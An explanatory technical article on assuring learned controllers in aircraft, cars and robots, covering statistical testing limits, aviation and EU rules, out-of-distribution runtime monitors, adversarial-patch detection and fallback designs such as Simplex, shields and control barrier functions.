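Importance sampling concentrates tests on conditions where failures are likely, then corrects for having done so. If condition $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in service and $q(x)$ in the tests, the estimated failure rate is

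$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose heavy rain at dusk occurs in one taxi run in 1,000, and a tester makes 1,000 runs, half of them in those conditions. Each of the rainy runs then has a weight of $0.001/0.5=0.002$. If ten of them fail and no other run does, the estimate is 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 runs. A tester who sampled conditions at random would need about 50,000 runs to see a single failure.

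However, the other 500 runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6% in ordinary conditions, which is 300 times the estimate. The low estimate is credible only if the tester has good reason to believe that nearly all failures happen in rain at dusk, and knows how often those conditions occur. If they are ten times as common as the tester thought, the failure rate will also be ten times as high.

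Simulation makes each run cheaper. A thousand copies of a simulator, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would cover three billion hours in about four months. The real failure rate is then at most

$$p\le\frac{3}{n}+s$$

where $s$ is the rate of real failures that the simulator cannot reproduce. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, $s$ also has to be below that level, and measuring it directly would take billions of real hours.

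Butler and Finelli found that faster testing helps most with systems that make few decisions. A system that receives one input a day, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, would need about 1.3 years of testing to reach their target. Flight controls typically process at least ten inputs per second, and their computers often need most of the time between inputs to process each one, which leaves little room to speed up testing on those computers. Today's simulators can run much faster, but they don't remove the problem of $s$.

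Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method tests dangerous situations that would take far too long to encounter on the road, but the crashes all came from human mistakes, so it can't reveal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

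Testing the network without the machine takes even less effort. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many random inputs it takes to show, with 99.9% confidence, that at least 99.9% of a network's outputs stay within a limit. One method needs 12,510 samples. Another needs 3.8 million because it estimates the whole distribution of outputs to within 0.1 percentage points. Neither number depends on the size of the network. Both methods require independent samples from the distribution of inputs in service, which are hard to get for camera images. The results also cover only single outputs, so engineers still have to analyse the closed loop.

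An approver can also count earlier evidence. If they judge it to be worth $m$ clean runs, the bound after $n$ new ones is roughly $3/(n+m)$. For example, if a previous version of the controller completed 2,500 clean runs and the new one 500, the bound is 0.1% with full credit for the old runs, 0.17% with half credit and 0.6% with none. To claim one failure in a billion hours after 500 hours of testing, the approver would have to value the earlier evidence at almost three billion hours, and the new test would hardly matter. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

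### What authorities ask for

A regulator can set a numerical limit, such as a maximum failure rate, prescribe a process for producing evidence, or require an architecture, such as a backup that takes over. Most of the new rules for AI prescribe a process.

EASA published its proposal NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. It covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight (EASA's Levels 1 and 2), including models trained by supervised and unsupervised learning (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains that the amount of evidence required depends on how much authority the AI has and how badly its failure could affect safety. In its September 2026 account of the framework, EASA asks for evidence from both normal and abnormal conditions and for monitoring in service,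 but does not specify a failure rate. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these general rules to existing regulations for each part of aviation.

ED-324, which SAE International publishes in America as ARP6983, would give developers a more detailed process. Publication was due in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now lists December. The August 2025 draft, summarised in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service. It leaves out information security, so developers would need other guidance on deliberate attacks. Performance thresholds come from the surrounding system's requirements.

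The draft also applies only to systems at level C or below on aviation's scale, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. For large aircraft, a level C failure should usually occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing that rate takes 300,000 flight hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft in constant use would accumulate in about four months.

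Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article sets no minimum. Backups or fail-safe plans "may" provide robustness, so the article permits an external safety mechanism without requiring one. The preamble gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its own operation outside set boundaries (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 75*).

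This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The delay gives standards bodies time to write the technical standards, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

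For many learned controllers, the duty will apply only through the rules for their own industry. For aircraft, that means EASA's proposal. For machinery, the Commission must write the requirements into the machinery regulation under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. A maker of robot arms therefore needs to follow the machinery regulation as well as the dates in the AI Act.

In the car industry, ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, sets out a process in which the manufacturer derives safety requirements for the AI from those for the vehicle, then argues from data, tests and monitoring that the AI meets them. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard behind much of car safety engineering, does set numerical limits. Its strictest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours of continuous operation. Showing that a system meets this limit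 would take about 34,000 years of operation without a dangerous failure. The standard highly recommends statistical testing at that level but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

| Document | What it mainly sets | Failure rate for the learned part | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
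| NPA 2025-07 | Process | None in EASA's account | Proposal |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Process, up to level C | Follows from the system's requirements | Draft |
| AI Act, Article 15 | General duty; backup optional | None; provider declares accuracy | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Process | Manufacturer must justify its own | Published |
| IEC 61508 | Number and process | Depends on the safety level | Published |

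A developer whose controller could cause a catastrophic failure can't rely on ED-324 alone. One option is to change the architecture so that an error by the controller no longer leads directly to an accident, and ASTM F3269 describes such an arrangement for aircraft. If the controller fails once in 100,000 hours, and a fallback handles all but one in 10,000 of those failures, the combined rate is

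$$10^{-5}\times 10^{-4}=10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}$$

Demonstrating the first figure takes 300,000 clean hours, and demonstrating the second takes 30,000 successful takeovers under realistic conditions. Both are feasible to test, but three billion hours is not. Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the fallback is no more likely to fail when the controller does.

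## Detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation

A fallback can take over from a failing controller only if something triggers the switch in time. A runtime monitor does this by checking the system while it operates and raising an alarm. Monitors differ mainly in what they check.

| What the monitor watches | Example of a warning sign in taxiing | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The input's likeness to the training data | Snow on the taxiway | An ordinary-looking image that the network misreads |
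| The network's internal activity | A pattern that went with large errors in tests | Errors with a new pattern |
| The network's stated confidence | Low confidence in the estimated offset | Confident mistakes |
| Agreement between sensors | Camera and satellite positions that differ | A fault that affects both in the same way |
| The physical state | An aircraft 1.2 m off the line and drifting outwards | Danger that develops too fast for a warning |

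Researchers have built methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, known as out-of-distribution detection, that check the input itself, the network's internal activity or its confidence. TaxiNet outputs only an offset and a heading, so a confidence check would need a different network.

### Scoring how strange an image is

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a detector for a simulated car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. A network estimates the distance to that vehicle from 20 camera images a second. Its training images included only light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. The detector works in four steps:

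1. Before operation, collect familiar images that played no part in training. Cai and Koutsoukos trained on 8,160 images and kept another 2,040 for this calibration set.
2. Give each calibration image a score for strangeness. One version of the detector compresses the image, rebuilds it and measures the difference, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar images. Another uses a network trained to map familiar images close to a single point, and measures the distance from that point.
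3. During operation, score each new image in the same way.
4. Compute the conformal p-value, which is the share of calibration images that are at least as strange as the new one.

If 20 of the 2,040 calibration images score as high as the new image or higher, then

$$p=\frac{20}{2{,}040}\approx 0.01$$

When new images come from the same source as the calibration images, their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Flagging every image with a p-value below 0.01 therefore flags about 1% of familiar images, however crude the scoring method is. This guarantee covers only false flags, and a detector with a useless score would miss nearly all unfamiliar images.

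### Why most alarms can be false

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones, and that one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. A million frames then include 100 unfamiliar ones, of which the detector flags 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal frames, so the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx 0.9\%$$

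At 20 frames a second, this detector produces about 720 false alarms an hour, or one every five seconds. Catching all the unfamiliar frames instead of 95% would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about half.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, apply the general formula to robot arms. If a share $\pi$ of runs fail, and the monitor flags a share $d$ of the failures and a share $f$ of the successes, then

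$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

The guarantee that at least 58% to 71% of alarms were real, depending on the settings, was possible only because failures were common in the tests. If a monitor flags half of all failures and a fifth of all successes, 71% of its alarms are real when half the runs fail, but only 2.5% are real when one run in 100 fails. An operator therefore has to recalculate the share of real alarms using the failure rate expected in service.

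### Waiting for more evidence

A monitor can wait until it has flagged several frames in a row before it raises an alarm. If false flags were independent, a run of three would start at about one frame in a million, and the 720 false alarms an hour would fall to one about every 14 hours. The alarm would also come at least two frames later, during which an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second travels half a metre, and the monitor would miss an unfamiliar frame that appears alone.

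Cai and Koutsoukos use a finer rule that also considers how small each p-value is. In its simplest form, the evidence $M$ starts at 1 and changes with each frame:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{p_t}}$$

A frame with $p=0.01$ multiplies the evidence $M$ by 5, one with $p=0.25$ leaves it unchanged, and one with a higher p-value reduces it. For familiar, independent frames, the factor averages 1, which makes $M$ a martingale, and the chance that $M$ ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. $M$ passes 1,000 after five frames, or a quarter of a second, if every frame has $p=0.01$, and after 16 frames if every frame has $p=0.1$, so the detector is slower to notice a milder change. The full method averages many formulas of this kind.

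Consecutive camera images are not independent. In one run under familiar conditions, the car passed a speed-limit sign that the detector reconstructed poorly, and the p-values could stay low while the sign was in view. Waiting for more frames filters out few false alarms when every frame contains the same odd object. The version of the detector that measures distance from a point uses only the last 5, 10 or 20 frames, on the assumption that images so close together differ mainly by random noise.

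In 200 simulated runs, both versions detected all 92 runs in which the rain exceeded the training range, and they raised at most two false alarms in the other 108. The average delay before the alarm was between 12 and 21 frames. With a 10-frame window, a higher threshold removed the one false alarm but lengthened the average delay from 14.4 to 17.8 frames. At 95 km/h, near its starting speed, the car would travel about 23 m before the alarm instead of 19 m.

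The absence of false alarms in the 108 runs is also weak evidence that they are rare. One run that Cai and Koutsoukos describe took 7 seconds. If that is typical, the runs total less than 13 minutes, which is consistent with as many as 14 false alarms an hour. The version that rebuilds images is also too slow when it generates 20 copies, because it needs about 75 milliseconds per frame and a new frame arrives every 50. The other version needs about 2 milliseconds.

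Heavy rain in a simulator may also be easy to detect. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* reports a test of a similar detector on airport images from Boeing. The training images showed aircraft and ground vehicles, and people were the unfamiliar class. The detector reached an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of about 0.85, which means it would rate a random image from the unfamiliar class as more unusual than a random familiar one about 85% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

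### A guard inside TaxiNet

A monitor can also look for signs of error inside the network. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues searched TaxiNet's activity for patterns that go with large errors (more than 1 m in offset or 5 degrees in heading). They used decision-tree learning on 5,554 test images to produce rules about the values of individual neurons in three of the network's last layers. One rule sets eight upper or lower limits on neuron values. It matched 755 images, and the network made a large error on all of them.

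When an image matches one of the selected rules, the guard discards it and takes another. After discarding ten images in a row, it aborts the run.

To calculate the effect on safety, the researchers built a probabilistic model of the closed loop. They divided the aircraft's sideways position into five ranges and its heading into three. They then used 11,108 labelled images to count how often the network estimated each range for each true range. For an aircraft pointing straight ahead, the heading estimate was right 67.5% of the time without the guard and 72.7% with it. At each step, the model draws an estimate using these probabilities, the steering rule selects left, right or straight ahead, and the aircraft moves to its next range. A program adds up the probabilities of all paths that break the 8 m taxiway limit or the 35-degree turning limit.

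| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images used | 100% | 82.1% |
| Average offset error | 1.19 m | 1.07 m |
| Average heading error | 7.9° | 6.4° |
| Leaves the taxiway within 30 steps | about 21% | about 14% |
| Turns too far within 30 steps | about 25% | about 13% |

The last two rows come from running the published model for 30 steps. The guard reduces the total chance of failure from almost half to just over a quarter, which is a real improvement but still too high a risk to approve an aircraft. The model is also coarse, since a single step can move the aircraft from one range to the next, so the comparison between flying with and without the guard is more trustworthy than the percentages.

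The calculated chance of an aborted run is tiny, on the order of one in a million. The guard rejects 17.9% of images, so the chance of ten rejections in a row is

$$0.179^{10}\approx 3\times 10^{-8}$$

at each step, or about one in a million over 30 steps. This treats the ten images as independent. If a shadow causes the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine as well, so aborts could be far more common in practice. The model also keeps the aircraft still while the guard takes new images.

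Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images the system sees in operation come from the same distribution as their test images. Their result is therefore evidence that the guard catches known kinds of error, but it doesn't show whether the guard works in unfamiliar conditions such as snow.

Podolinsky and colleagues tested their monitor on new tasks. The monitor is a small network that computes a failure score from the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. Its alarm threshold has to limit both false alarms and failures caught too late. In 4 to 7 of 14 tests, depending on the target, no threshold could meet both limits, which is useful to know before deployment. In the remaining tests, both limits held on familiar tasks, but the false-alarm limit held on new tasks in only 40% to 86% of cases.

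On a real robot, the share of failures caught in time, averaged over all false-alarm rates up to 40%, fell from 47.6% for familiar tasks to 25.8% for new ones. Alarms unrelated to failure would average about 20%.

### Checking the camera against the joints

A robot arm has sensors that measure the angle of each joint, and a patch stuck on the table cannot change their readings. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use these readings to detect patches that make robots fail at many different tasks. They found that such patches distort how the network represents the robot, for instance by producing robot-like features where there is no robot.

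From the joint angles, the arm's known shape and the camera's position, the monitor calculates which parts of the image should show the robot. It then examines the network's features for each part of the image and gives more weight to parts that resemble the robot more than the background. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1. If $r_k$ is the distance from part $k$ to the nearest part where the robot should be, the disagreement is

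$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,r_k^2}$$

When all the weight lies where the robot should be, $D$ is zero. If a quarter of it lies 100 pixels away, $D$ is 50 pixels. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the defence blocks the suspicious parts of the image from influencing the network.

Wang and colleagues tested two models on four sets of simulated tasks. The joint check's average AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.999 for each attack. It outperformed image-only detectors most when the attack added a natural-looking second arm, scoring 0.974 and 0.950 on the two models, compared with 0.781 and 0.713 for the best image-only detector. An image-only detector did slightly better than the joint check against ordinary patches on one of the models.

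In another test, a real arm had to put a toy duck in a bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs without an attack patch and 5 of 20 with one. With the defence on, the monitor detected the attack in all 20 runs and the arm succeeded in 16. In simulation, the defence hardly changed the success rate on clean images.

Attackers who know about the defence can try to keep $D$ low. Wang and colleagues used full knowledge of the monitor to train one type of attack to cause errors while avoiding detection. When the training put little weight on avoiding detection, the monitor caught the attack. With more weight on it, the attack eventually did no more harm than a patch of random noise. A second attack, designed to leave the robot's features intact, lost its effect in a similar way. These results are good but cover only one model and one set of tasks. Outside researchers should still attack the defence,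 as Tramèr and colleagues did with earlier defences.

The check also misses any attack that makes the network misplace the duck but not the arm, because such an attack produces no disagreement. The monitor kept working under changed light and backgrounds, but it depends on an accurate camera position. If the camera mount slipped, the monitor would compare the image with the wrong region and might raise an alarm. That alarm could be useful, because many of these models perform badly when the camera has moved.

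### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous ones

Unfamiliar inputs are not always harmful. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of these settings, the motion looked very unlike the training runs but the pole stayed up. Cai and Koutsoukos got a similar result with lines painted on a simulated road to mislead a self-driving network. Their detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69.

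The opposite error, missing an unfamiliar input, is more dangerous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that was trained to tell aircraft, cats and trucks apart and then shown dogs. A detector that measured distance between the network's features reached an AUROC of only 0.537, where chance is 0.5. Training had not required the network to separate cats from dogs, so it represented them similarly. A network trained only to find a centreline may likewise not represent a fuel hose lying across the taxiway, and a monitor that reads its features could then miss the hose.

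A network's stated confidence is also an unreliable sign of whether an input is unfamiliar. Confidence is low when an input fits several of the trained classes about equally well, which can happen with a familiar but blurred image. Li and colleagues point out that a network trained on cars and trucks may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog has the features that the network uses to tell trucks from cars. Larger models and more training data did not remove these errors.

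Choosing better features helps only if someone knows in advance what kind of unfamiliar input to detect. When Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar images to pick the most useful features, average AUROC rose by more than 0.1. But the features that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse.

### No detector works for every shift

Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs also has a mathematical limit. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved several impossibility theorems and identified conditions under which detection can be learned. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened one of the negative results. They showed that even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, so that a perfect detector always exists, no learning method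 can find a good detector for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, however many familiar examples it collects.

Any finite set of training examples is consistent with infinitely many ranges of familiar inputs. Suppose the training images have brightness levels of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. An image at 0.5 may be familiar, if training happened to skip that level, or it may be the first sign of a new condition. The examples are consistent with both explanations, but a detector has to classify the image as either familiar or unfamiliar.

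Further assumptions make detection possible. Suppose every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove positive results for cases where probability varies smoothly enough across inputs.

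These assumptions are hard to justify for camera images. Rain that gradually gets heavier leaves no gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Even if inputs vary along only ten dimensions, filling the region with examples a tenth of the range apart in each dimension takes about ten billion of them. Despite the theorem, detectors may still be useful against rain or any other named change. But an approver should read a detector's test results as evidence about the changes tested, and give little weight to a general claim that it recognises anything new.

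### When to monitor the physical state instead

Lin and colleagues propose to monitor the safety property directly. Their monitor predicts the machine's next few positions and calculates the safety score $\hat\rho$ from them, which is positive when the property holds. It raises an alarm if the score falls below a margin $C$:

$$\hat\rho_t<C_t$$

During operation, the method widens the margin whenever a prediction was too optimistic by more than the margin, and otherwise shrinks it slightly. Over a long time, the margin is too small in only the share of steps the designer chose, such as 10%, even if conditions change unexpectedly.

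That guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With the settings Lin and colleagues chose, the share of errors after $T$ steps is within $181/T$ of the 10% target. After 18,100 steps it is within one percentage point, but after 200 steps the bound still allows almost any share. Their tests with a small simulated car lasted at most 200 steps. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate, so errors could cluster at the most dangerous moments.

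The method still performed best in the tests. The car steered by 21 laser distance readings, and the researchers removed five of them. Plain predictions then gave advance warning of 48% of safety violations, and adding a fixed margin raised this to 56%. Using the adaptive margin and retraining the predictor on the new conditions raised it further. The monitor could give at most five steps' warning, so the machine also needs a fallback that can act within that time.

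Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor knows the machine's true position and the location of every obstacle. A monitor that took the aircraft's position from TaxiNet's own estimate could read zero while a constant error in that estimate held the aircraft off the line.

For a taxiing aircraft, it is better to monitor the physical state if a separate sensor, such as an accurate satellite receiver, can measure it. The safety property is already a limit on distance from the line, and the aircraft usually drifts slowly enough for a warning to help. An aircraft that is 1 m off the line and drifting outwards at 0.2 m/s has 2.5 seconds before it exceeds the 1.5 m limit. Monitoring the physical state would also avoid many false alarms, because unfamiliar weather would not trigger a warning as long as the aircraft kept to the line.

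The braking car is a harder case because its distance to the vehicle ahead comes only from the camera network. In one run in heavy rain, the network's estimate was wrong by almost 11 m and the car hit the vehicle. A state monitor using the same estimate would have had the same error. Unless the car has radar or another independent distance measurement, its operator needs a monitor on the camera images and must accept some false alarms.

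## Adding a fallback that takes over in time

An alarm helps only if the machine can still avoid the accident when it sounds. Many monitors also have to recognise the network's mistakes, and nobody can list the inputs that cause those. Engineers can instead make safety depend on a separate component whose guarantee holds whatever the learned controller outputs. The reasoning is short:

1. The machine starts in a safe state, meaning one from which a fallback controller can keep the safety property for all later time.
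2. In every control cycle, a program works out where the learned controller's command would take the machine. If the next state is also safe, the command goes through.
3. If the next state is not safe, the fallback acts instead. The machine is still in a safe state, so the fallback can keep it in one.

The machine therefore never leaves the safe states, and the argument assumes nothing about the network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that developers can therefore change the learned controller without repeating the proof. Even if an attacker controls every pixel and makes the network output a harmful command, the program will block that command.

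The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind, called Auto GCAS, which takes over from a human pilot instead of a network. It predicts the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre (roll the wings level, then pull up) and engages when that path comes too close to the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

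### What has to be true

The guarantee depends on four premises:

- **Known dynamics.** The program must be able to predict how the machine will respond to a command, or at least put limits on the response.
- **Trustworthy state estimates.** The program needs the machine's position and speed from a source that the learned controller's errors cannot affect.
- **A safe action that always exists.** A car can brake to a standstill. An aeroplane in flight can't stop, so its fallback might fly a circle in clear airspace.
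- **Enough time.** The fallback must still work after the delays of the computer, the brakes or the control surfaces.

Even when all four hold, the fallback protects only the safety property its designers specified. Hobbs and colleagues don't regard it as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. A fallback also adds cost, parts that can fail and ways for an intruder to get in. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple controller could do the whole job, and question the need for one where a failure would do little harm.

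### Defining safe states by the fallback's path

A car 10 m from a wall at 20 m/s has not hit anything, but it is about to. The safe set therefore has to be smaller than the set of states that satisfy the safety property at this moment. If $C_A$ is that larger set, and $\varphi_b(t;x)$ is the state the machine reaches after $t$ seconds when the fallback takes over in state $x$, then the safe set is

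$$C_S=\{x:\ \varphi_b(t;x)\in C_A\ \text{ for all } t\ge 0\}$$

Since a program cannot simulate the fallback forever, it simulates it for a limited time and checks that the path stays in $C_A$ and ends in a backup set, a small region where the machine can remain safe indefinitely. For a car, this could be the set of states where it is stopped in front of the obstacle.

If the fallback brakes the taxiing aircraft from 5 m/s at 1 m/s² without steering, the aircraft takes 5 seconds to stop and rolls 12.5 m. If it starts 1 m off the centreline, drifting outwards at 0.2 m/s, it drifts another 0.5 m as it slows and stops exactly on Boeing's 1.5 m limit. With the same drift from 1.1 m, it would stop beyond the limit, so that starting state is outside the safe set even though the aircraft is still within the limit. A fallback that also steered back towards the line could recover the aircraft from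 further out, so the learned controller could be left in control over a wider range of states.

Engineers can calculate the safe set for a simple machine in advance and store it as a formula. This is often too hard for complex machines, so the program has to predict the fallback's path during operation. That takes more onboard computing, and longer predictions are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

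### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler fallback, and a rule for switching between them. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the rule with a small ground vehicle whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. The same rule works for a car.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. To stop, it needs

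$$20\times 0.2+\frac{20^2}{2\times 5}=4+40=44\ \text{m}$$

Switching at 44 m could still be too late, because the program checks only once per cycle. If a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds and the learned controller may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the car can travel 2.01 m and reach 20.2 m/s before the next check. It then needs

$$2.01+20.2\times 0.2+\frac{20.2^2}{2\times 5}=2.01+4.04+40.80\approx 46.9\ \text{m}$$

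The fallback must therefore take over if the obstacle is less than about 46.9 m away. At 47 m, the program can allow one more cycle of acceleration. The car then has 44.99 m left and needs 44.84 m to stop, so it comes to rest 15 cm before the obstacle.

This assumes that the car holds its speed while the brakes respond. If it keeps accelerating during the delay, the switching distance rises to 48.5 m. The assumed braking rate matters much more. On a wet road that allowed braking at only 3 m/s², a car that switched at 46.9 m would hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s. An engineer who expects a braking rate between 4 and 5 m/s² has to use 4, which raises the switching distance to 57 m.

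The program has to check whether the fallback would still work after the learned controller's next command. A popular alternative is to simulate the learned controller and switch when it is about to crash, but *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that this doesn't guarantee safety. If the program simulates one second ahead, it won't predict a collision until the obstacle is about 20 m away, when the car needs 44 m to stop.

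The fallback can even be a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the program can check each path the fallback proposes before relying on it. If the fallback fails to find a new safe path, the machine follows the last one that passed the check. The guarantee therefore depends on the path checker and the model of the machine, which still need verification.

ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, is based on Simplex. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as the first ASTM standard for runtime assurance. It allows several fallbacks, for example one that avoids the ground and another that keeps the aircraft out of forbidden airspace. Their manoeuvres may conflict. One experimental design handles the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may enter forbidden airspace to avoid hitting the ground. A second edition of the standard also allows designs that modify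 commands instead of switching.

### Shields for discrete models

If a model has a finite number of states and actions, a program can work out in advance which actions to forbid. The result is a shield. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, describe the calculation as a safety game, in which the machine's surroundings act as an opponent. It can run backwards from the failures:

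1. Mark every state that breaks the safety property.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, if the surroundings do their worst.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks nothing new.
4. In operation, block every action that could lead to a marked state.

A robot is rolling along a row of squares towards a ledge. At each step it can lower its speed by one, hold it or raise it by one, and then it moves that many squares. With four squares left and a speed of three, if it slows down, it moves two squares and can still stop in time. If it holds its speed, it will have one square left and will have to move at least two on the next step. The shield therefore blocks holding speed and speeding up.

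Some shields give the learned controller a list of permitted actions before it chooses, and others replace a bad choice afterwards. Both kinds block only actions that could eventually force a violation in the model. They can be less restrictive than a Simplex rule built around one fallback, because any sequence of safe actions can be used to avoid the violation.

The calculation must cover every state the machine can reach, so it is practical only for fairly small models. Könighofer and colleagues describe a version that runs during operation and analyses only the next few steps. Its computing time has no guaranteed limit, so it suits machines that can wait for the result, but not a car travelling at 20 m/s.

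Another version accounts for chance by calculating the probability that each action will preserve the safety property and blocking actions whose probability is below a threshold. Researchers used this method to enforce 43 safety properties in 31 Atari games, with a shield that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. A designer can trade some safety for performance, so an approver needs to know the threshold and how far ahead the shield looks.

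### Changing a command as little as possible

Steering angles and accelerations vary continuously, so there is no list of actions to block. A safety filter instead looks for the permitted command closest to the one the learned controller proposed. Many filters use a control barrier function, $h(x)$, which works like a safety certificate: it is at least zero in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter allows a command $u$ only if

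$$\dot h(x,u)+\alpha\,h(x)\ \ge\ 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of $h$.) At the edge of the safe set, $h$ is zero and the condition forbids it to fall. Further inside, $h$ may fall, but only at a limited rate.

Among the commands that the machine can carry out and that meet this condition, the filter picks the one that solves

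$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2$$

where $u_{\text{des}}$ is the learned controller's command. If that command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

For the car, ignore the brake delay. With $d$ metres to the obstacle and a speed of $v$, a suitable barrier function is the distance left over after full braking:

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{10}$$

The distance shrinks at $v$ metres per second, and an acceleration $u$ changes the speed, so $\dot h=-v-vu/5$. Putting this into the condition gives a limit on the acceleration:

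$$u\ \le\ \frac{5\,\alpha h}{v}-5$$

The table shows this limit at 20 m/s for two choices of $\alpha$, capped at the car's maximum acceleration of 2 m/s².

| Distance to obstacle | $h$ | Limit with $\alpha=1$ | Limit with $\alpha=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 m | 28 m | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 64 m | 24 m | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 | 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 44 m | 4 m | −4 m/s² | 0 |
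| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

If the learned controller commands 2 m/s² at 64 m, the filter with $\alpha=1$ sends 1 m/s². If it commands gentle braking there, the filter leaves the command unchanged. With a smaller $\alpha$, the filter intervenes earlier and more gradually. Full braking meets the condition whenever $h$ is at least zero, so the filter can always find a permitted command. Without that property, the minimisation might have no solution and the guarantee would fail.

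Real machines don't follow their models exactly. Hobbs and colleagues therefore give a version in which the condition must hold for every disturbance within stated limits, such as any wind up to a certain strength. This preserves the guarantee but leads to earlier intervention. The limits have to be right, because a stronger wind could push the machine out of the safe set.

### Choosing between switching and filtering

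| | Switching | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Performance lost | Nothing until the switch, then everything the learned controller adds | Often small changes, starting further from the limit |
| What the proof needs | A fallback and a check that it still works | A barrier function and proof that a permitted command always exists |
| Return of control | A separate rule | Automatic |

Without the brake delay, the car's switching rule would wait until the obstacle was 42.8 m away and then brake fully. The filter with $\alpha=1$ starts limiting the car's acceleration at 68 m, but passengers would hardly notice its first corrections. Hobbs and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a simple moving mass, where the filters intervened more smoothly than the switching rule and were slightly more cautious.

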